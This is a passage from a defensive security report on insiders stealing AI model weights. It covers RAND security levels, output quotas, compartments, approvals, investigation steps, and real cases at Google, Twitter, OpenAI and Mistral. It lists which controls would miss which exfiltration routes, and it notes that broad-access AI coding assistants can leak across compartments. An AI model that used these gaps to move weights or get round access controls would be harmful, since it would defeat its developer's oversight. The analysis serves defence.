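RAND's other example caps everyone's combined output at less than 1 percent of the weights per year. For the same model, that is 10 gigabytes, so the theft would take ten years whether one person or 50 took part. The two examples conflict, since 50 people using their full quotas could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A company should set the total first, then divide it into quotas. The experts also debated these limits heatedly. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

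Compartments divide access so that nobody holds everything a theft requires. The person who runs the storage system for the weights shouldn't also hold the decryption keys, write the interface code or approve copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see compartments as the main structural defense against a planted employee, because that person would be able to reach only one area. They also warn that internal AI tools with broad access, such as coding assistants, can show one compartment's information to someone in another. An AI agent should therefore have no more access than the person it works for.

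### When two insiders cooperate

Suppose each person who can copy the weights has an independent 1 percent chance of having been recruited. The table shows the chance that a company has enough recruited people for a theft.

| People who can copy | One can act alone | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |

Two-person approval helps much more in a small group, so a company needs both controls. But it is optimistic to assume that insiders are recruited independently, because a recruiter who already has one engineer can ask her which colleague is in debt or unhappy.

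A careless approver may be a bigger problem than a corrupt one. If approvers accept 30 percent of false requests, the chance that someone in the group of 20 is recruited and gets a copy with a single request is about 5 percent (0.18 × 0.3), roughly three times the 1.7 percent risk from two recruited people. The company can test whether approvers check requests by occasionally sending them a false one.

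| Control | Human routes it limits | What gets past it | Effect of a second insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | Bribery, extortion, placement | Pressure on those who remain | A pair is harder to recruit |
| Two-person approval | One bribed, threatened or deceived employee | An approver who doesn't check | Defeats it, if the second person can approve |
| Interface that hides the weights | Most staff and vendors' workers | People who maintain the interface | The pair can approve a harmful change to its code |
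| Limit on total output | Network theft by anyone | Removal of a drive; an administrator who can raise the limit | None, unless one of them controls the limit |
| Compartments | A placed candidate with one role | Someone who changes teams and keeps old access | The pair can combine two compartments |

RAND plans for pairs at SL4, where neither one person nor two can physically reach the weights without further approval.

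These controls do little against executives who approve access for an outside party. RAND's SL4 therefore includes vetting investors, giving the security team a real veto, and telling staff how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report illegitimate access that involves a senior official.

### RAND's personnel measures and their costs

RAND's rules for people are split between its two reports, and the most intrusive ones come from 2026.

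| Level | Weights (2024) | Added for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, simulated phishing | Exit procedures, whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for those with access | New-hire screening, spot checks, automated behavior monitoring |
| 4 | A reliability program for those with direct access, some monitoring, occasional integrity tests | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, compulsory vacations and duty rotation |
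| 5 | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for executives and staff with sensitive access | Government-cleared staff, no remote work, travel restrictions, on-site living quarters |

A developer that protects only its weights could therefore meet RAND's SL4 without asking anyone about their relationships. Some of the 2026 rules would still help. For example, duty rotation temporarily puts someone else in the engineer's job, and that person may find a backup the engineer created or an exception she arranged. Rotation also increases the number of people who have had access, which works against the cap of 20, unless the developer rotates people within the approved group.

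The evidence for some of these measures is thin. RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well integrity tests predict behavior, although some tests have deterred misconduct.

The drawbacks start at SL3, where RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4, it expects about 100 people. Many existing tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) need full access to the weights, so SL3 would rule out their normal use. That is awkward because much of this research aims to make models safer. RAND suggests an isolated network where researchers can use any code they like. This seems the best compromise, but it is expensive and hard to scale.

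Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how a company operates. Level 5 bars people from working across the most sensitive compartments, which is especially hard in AI research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Preparing the buildings and cleared staff can take years. The experts in that study mostly agreed that the strict measures were costly and that strong attackers made them necessary, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the cost.

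### What AI developers promise

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it required for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic counted an insider as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard would therefore not require protection against the hypothetical engineer, even if nobody had recruited her.

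In 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to defend against such people by ending lasting access to the weights, requiring a reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights as a trap. But meeting a standard that excludes these people doesn't show that a company could stop them, even though they are the best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also aims to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behavior by insiders. For the industry, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access,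 up to the chief executive, couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, so they aren't promises.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers only threats caused largely by the model's own actions.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. This is clearer than most promises, but RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders. According to Constantin, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Outsiders can't tell from that statement which insiders OpenAI's controls should stop.

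### Former intelligence officers and locked rooms

Hiring gives a better idea of how seriously the companies take the threat. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

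Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI has also closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance who can run complex inquiries for months. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for only three years' experience in a similar role. One of Anthropic's internal-risk jobs includes sensitive interviews. But Huxiu also reports that security teams at these companies have no veto, a power RAND considers necessary at SL4.

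The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in staff activity and document access. Anthropic requires several employees to authorize access to core datasets.

None of the accounts shows how many thefts these efforts have prevented. Locked rooms mainly protect conversations and screens, and an engineer with permission to copy the weights from her own desk wouldn't need to enter one.

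### What to do after a flag

Suppose an alert shows that the engineer's account read all the weights overnight, with no matching task. If data is still leaving, the security team should first stop the transfer. The order of the later steps also matters, because carelessness early on can destroy evidence or ruin an innocent person's reputation.

1. *Preserve the records.* Copy the logs, door records and approvals before any automatic deletion, and note who handled them. Keep them where neither the engineer nor her team can change them.
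2. *Keep the group small.* An investigator, a lawyer and someone from human resources are usually enough. The lawyer should decide what the group may read, since the rules on private messages differ between countries. Leave out her manager at first, who might warn her or be involved.
3. *Write down the innocent explanations and test them first.* A scheduled job, an AI agent or a hacker with her password could each have caused the alert. A hacker would probably have used an unfamiliar device. To avoid naming her, ask for the whole team's task list for that week.
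4. *Narrow her access quietly.* Under RAND's SL3, permissions expire anyway, so the company can let hers lapse or make the whole team reapply. If the danger looks serious, remove her access at once, even if this alerts her. Losing some evidence is better than losing the weights.
5. *Decide whether to call law enforcement.* Call if there is good evidence that weights have left, that a foreign service is involved or that someone is in danger. The authorities may want her to keep working so they can watch her. The company can agree to that without letting her copy weights.
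6. *Interview her once the records are safe.* Ask early whether anyone has threatened her, and repeat the company's promise to staff who come forward.
7. *Close the case by a set date.* Someone outside the group should decide whether to extend it. If she is innocent, restore her access and record what caused the alert.

The last step is easy to neglect. A record of false alarms shows the company how often innocent people trigger an alert, which it needs to know to judge the next one. The file may also be worth keeping because it could prove useful years later, as the note about Ana Montes did. But a manager who saw it might hold it against an innocent engineer for years, so only the investigators should have access, and they should delete it after a fixed period.

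The procedure needs a separate route for suspicions about executives. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, recommends giving others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. An independent director should lead any inquiry into the chief executive, and the security team should be able to call that director without permission.

### Harms and safeguards

An engineer who collects evidence of a safety problem for a regulator may look like a thief at first, because she opens files outside her usual work, contacts outsiders and hides both from her manager. If staff believe that the insider-risk team will investigate people like her, some will keep quiet about problems, including security problems.

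It can be hard to tell whether a company dismissed someone for leaking or for raising security concerns. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said afterward that he had warned the board about weak protection against foreign spies and that this had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but a colleague with similar concerns might well decide not to raise them. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has since dismissed three researchers after another leak inquiry.

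RAND's order is sensible because whistleblower protection appears at level 2 for insights and behavior monitoring only at level 3. In Version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic promises to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, to offer more than one recipient for reports and to protect reporters from retaliation. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements won't stop people from raising safety concerns. These are good terms, but they cover that policy, not every complaint an employee might have about an investigation. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on the reports, but the public has no regular figures that would show whether staff trust the system.

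A developer can easily add two safeguards. An independent director should have to approve any inquiry into someone who has recently raised a concern. The developer should also log every search the investigators make and have someone outside their team review the log, since people who can read everyone's messages are insiders too.

Biased suspicion is easier to measure than reluctance to report concerns. Suppose engineers from one country make up 20 percent of the staff but half of the people whom investigators clear. Those engineers are then four times as likely as their colleagues to be investigated and cleared. That gap would be a strong reason to look for bias in how investigators choose cases, although a difference in roles could also explain it. The analyst who first reviews an alert usually doesn't need the person's name or nationality, so the company can hide both.

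Evidence on whether security rules make employees leave is weaker. Some engineers would probably leave a company that asked about their relationships or restricted their vacations, and a rival would gain whatever they know. Limits on copying and output are less likely to drive people away, because they apply to everyone with access and don't involve anyone's private life. A company should introduce these limits first and keep the personal rules for the few people who can copy the weights. It can try a new rule with some teams before others and compare how many people resign.

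## Checking the threat model against known cases

Most of the testing so far has used a hypothetical engineer. Real cases are a better test because nobody designed them to fit a framework. Three cases involve employees of large technology companies, and a fourth involves an outsider who allegedly followed a company's staff. Prosecutors brought all four in the Northern District of California.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-center secrets

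Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors accused him of moving more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in the year from May 2022. A later indictment put the number above 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, network cards and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training large AI models. The charges didn't involve model weights.

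According to the first indictment, from March 2024, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when it detected a separate upload to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched his older network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

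The U.S. Department of Justice accused Ding of secretly affiliating himself with Chinese AI companies while he took the files. One of them, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. None of this shows that either company asked him to steal.

A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the evidence included his application to a Chinese talent program, in which he proposed to help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. The theft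 convictions stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.

### Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

In 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees and a Saudi intermediary with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships, allegedly received up to $300,000 and a Hublot watch from a Saudi official, according to Gonzales in *Two Twitter Employees Charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia*. Ali Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, whose job was to help keep the service running. Prosecutors said he met the official in Washington in May 2015, began looking up users' private data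 within about a week, and went through more than 6,000 accounts in six months.

The data included email addresses and internet addresses that can reveal a user's location, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Saudis recruited Twitter workers to spy on critics, U.S. says*. Some of the accounts belonged to prominent opponents of the Saudi government. Prosecutors said neither man's job required him to look at such data.

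The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. That December, Twitter questioned him, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and avoided trial. Abouammo stayed in the United States. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent, among other charges, and a judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. After an appeal, the court scheduled a new sentencing for June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

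### The recording device at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is still an allegation. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 hid it there about two days earlier, though he was not authorized to enter the room.

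*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before he allegedly planted the recorder, the engineer asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a recorder with an encrypted memory card. Office cameras placed him near the room on ten days that month, though *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) mentions only half a dozen occasions. The room had no camera until after staff found the recorder. The new camera filmed him looking behind the television on October 5, and the FBI arrested him on October 9.

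The recorder may have captured nothing. OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from the memory card, and ABC News quotes the company as saying it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

It is also unclear whether anyone directed him. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also alleged a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for his wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his entire bail.

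These contacts deserve investigation, but each could have an innocent explanation. An ordinary employer might also pursue an AI engineer several times. Saudi consulates have paid bail for citizens accused of crimes unrelated to spying, including a student in Oregon charged over a fatal hit-and-run in 2016.

On November 24, Judge Alex Tse, who had ordered the engineer held in October, released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The only charge in late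 November was still intercepting oral communications, so a threat model that uses this case should list as unknown who, if anyone, directed the engineer.

### A man who allegedly followed employees

In *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI affidavit from October 2026, Wong alleges that a Russian citizen entered the United States illegally that summer with instructions and money to gather information for Russia. He allegedly followed employees of a large technology and defense company, placed electronic surveillance devices and obtained forged identity documents. Prosecutors charged him with stalking and acting as a foreign agent. The affidavit doesn't name the company, which may not develop AI models, and the accused man wasn't an insider. The case is relevant to the threat model because someone who learns where employees live and whom they meet could then bribe or threaten them.

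### The cases beside the frameworks

The last column names the control most likely to have stopped the method that each person used or allegedly used.

| Case | RAND entry | ATT&CK steps | MITRE's insider knowledge base and the CERT models | Signs visible beforehand | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None of the five human entries; needs the added row for a self-motivated insider | Valid Accounts (T1078), Data Staged (T1074), Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | Knowledge base fits well; CERT's entitled independent fits except for the timing | Hidden jobs at other companies, uploads to a personal account | Block uploads from work laptops to personal accounts |
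| Twitter | Bribes and cooperation | Valid Accounts, Data from Information Repositories (T1213); removal barely fits | Knowledge base fits the lookups; CERT's espionage model fits best | Expensive gift, lookups with no matching task | Remove access from jobs that don't need it; require a reason for each lookup |
| OpenAI (alleged) | Physical access; a human entry only if someone directed him | Audio Capture (T1123) and Hardware Additions (T1200), both partly | Both fit poorly | Questions about rooms, time spent nearby | A locked door and regular searches of the room |
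| Followed employees (alleged) | None; could prepare for extortion | Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589), partly | Neither applies, since there was no insider | A stranger near staff or their homes | Quick reporting to security and the police |

Twitter is the only case confirmed to fit one of RAND's five human entries. A reviewer who copied only those entries would have had no row for Ding's case and would have needed to add one for self-motivated insiders.

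ATT&CK describes Ding's uploads well but doesn't fit the OpenAI allegation well. Audio Capture mainly covers software that listens through a computer's own microphone, and Hardware Additions covers devices that someone connects to a system to gain access, but the recorder allegedly used the television only for power. A network team could have monitored every computer in the building without detecting the recorder. MITRE's planned insider framework should suit this case better because it will include physical and organizational components.

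### Controls that would have missed these thefts

Limits on outgoing data are among the best protections for weights, but they would have done little to stop Ding at Google. The evidence against him involved more than 2,000 pages. At a generous 100 kilobytes per page, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, which he could have taken in one month under RAND's example quota of 1 gigabyte. RAND cautiously assumes that a tenth of a model is useful, which for a 1-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes, or 500 times as much. A developer therefore needs another control for documents that explain how to find, reach or run the weights, such as software on work laptops that detects copying from restricted files.

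Ding uploaded the files to a storage service that his employer owned, so a rule that blocked only other companies' services would not have stopped the upload. The same problem could arise at an AI developer whose staff have personal accounts with the company's cloud provider. The rule should distinguish company accounts from personal ones, even on the same service.

At Twitter, the stolen data was smaller still. A person can memorize an email address or send it in a text message, so upload limits would not have helped. An alert for unusually many lookups might have caught Alzabarah but not Abouammo, whom prosecutors accused of looking into only a few accounts. Requiring a reason for each lookup would have covered both, if someone checked the reasons.

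All these judgments assume that the insider wouldn't have changed plans. If Google had blocked Ding's uploads, he could have photographed his screen. That would have taken longer and increased his risk of discovery, but might still have worked for 2,000 pages. Nobody can photograph terabytes of weights, so a control that only delays the theft of documents may stop the theft of a model.

### What the cases suggest about timing and warning signs

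Reviewing the month before a resignation, as CERT advises, would have found only the end of Ding's theft. His main series of uploads stopped almost eight months before he resigned, and Google could find them only because it still had the older records. A one-month review would cover the case xAI alleged in an August 2025 lawsuit, in which one of its engineers copied confidential files three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. A company should keep records of who read or copied its weights for several years, since these take up very little space compared with the weights.

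The most informative signs at Google and Twitter were a hidden outside relationship and access that no task explained. A company can make such signs rare among innocent staff, but a dishonest employee can ignore a rule that requires disclosing outside relationships. Ding didn't tell Google about his Chinese companies, although he was promoting one of them to investors. A developer could search company registers and conference programs once a year for the names of the few people who can copy weights, and tell them in advance that it does this.

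The signs in the OpenAI case look much stronger now than they would have in September. Employees ask about meeting rooms every day, and anyone with a desk nearby would appear on the same cameras. Before staff found the recorder, an analyst who investigated everyone who fit that pattern would have bothered many innocent people. A weekly search behind the television would have taken less effort and been more likely to find the recorder.

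Each company also handled its first suspicion differently. Google accepted Ding's explanation in early December and apparently didn't search his older activity until it heard about the conference. Twitter confronted Alzabarah, who left the country the next day. OpenAI installed a camera and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested the engineer three days before his scheduled one-way flight to Riyadh. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had a physical device to investigate. Still, these cases are a good reason to search a suspect's full access history, and decide whether to call law enforcement, before interviewing them.

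Ding's case also shows why a threat model shouldn't depend on proving who was behind a theft. The court's rulings on espionage didn't change which files left Google or which control might have stopped them. Courthouse News reports that Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges for lack of government sponsorship, because the law didn't require it. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January, but by September Chhabria had thrown out those convictions over what Ding knew and intended, leaving only the ones for trade-secret theft.

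### Evidence from people who were caught

Four cases are too few to show how often AI companies face each kind of insider, and they aren't a random sample. American prosecutors learned of all four and chose to make charges public. Other cases might stay secret because a company prefers to dismiss the thief quietly or an intelligence agency prefers to keep watching. The four cases also come from a single court district with unusually many technology companies.

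Careless insiders are probably also more likely to be caught. Ding presented his start-up in public, Alzabarah looked up thousands of accounts, and whoever built the OpenAI recorder left it where staff could find it. A more careful insider would leave fewer traces, so a security team that learns only from these cases may prepare mainly for careless ones. But a lack of evidence doesn't prove that skilled spies are present. Bhutia reports in *Espionage Comes For AI* that a former Anthropic researcher was "90 percent" certain that China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Without published evidence, outsiders can't judge how reliable that estimate is.

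Three of the four cases involve links to China or Saudi Arabia, but they can't settle the argument over nationality, because the FBI looks especially hard for certain governments' agents. Abouammo was also an American citizen, and he is the only person in these cases whom a jury convicted as a foreign agent and whose conviction a judge let stand.

The largest gap is that none of these cases involved stolen model weights. The insiders took documents or user data, or allegedly tried to record conversations. A recruited employee may already have stolen a leading model's weights without it becoming public. If so, the employee's job was probably more like Alzabarah's than Ding's, because reliability engineers often have broad access to production systems, and an AI developer's production systems have to load the weights.

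One public leak of weights involved someone with authorized access, though apparently no recruiter. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its older models. The leaked version stored each weight at reduced precision, and each of its files was under 50 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop. The leaker worked for neither Mistral nor one of its vendors, so a threat model covering only those two groups would have missed this route. A developer should list every customer and partner that holds a copy of its weights and ask each one how many of its people can read them.
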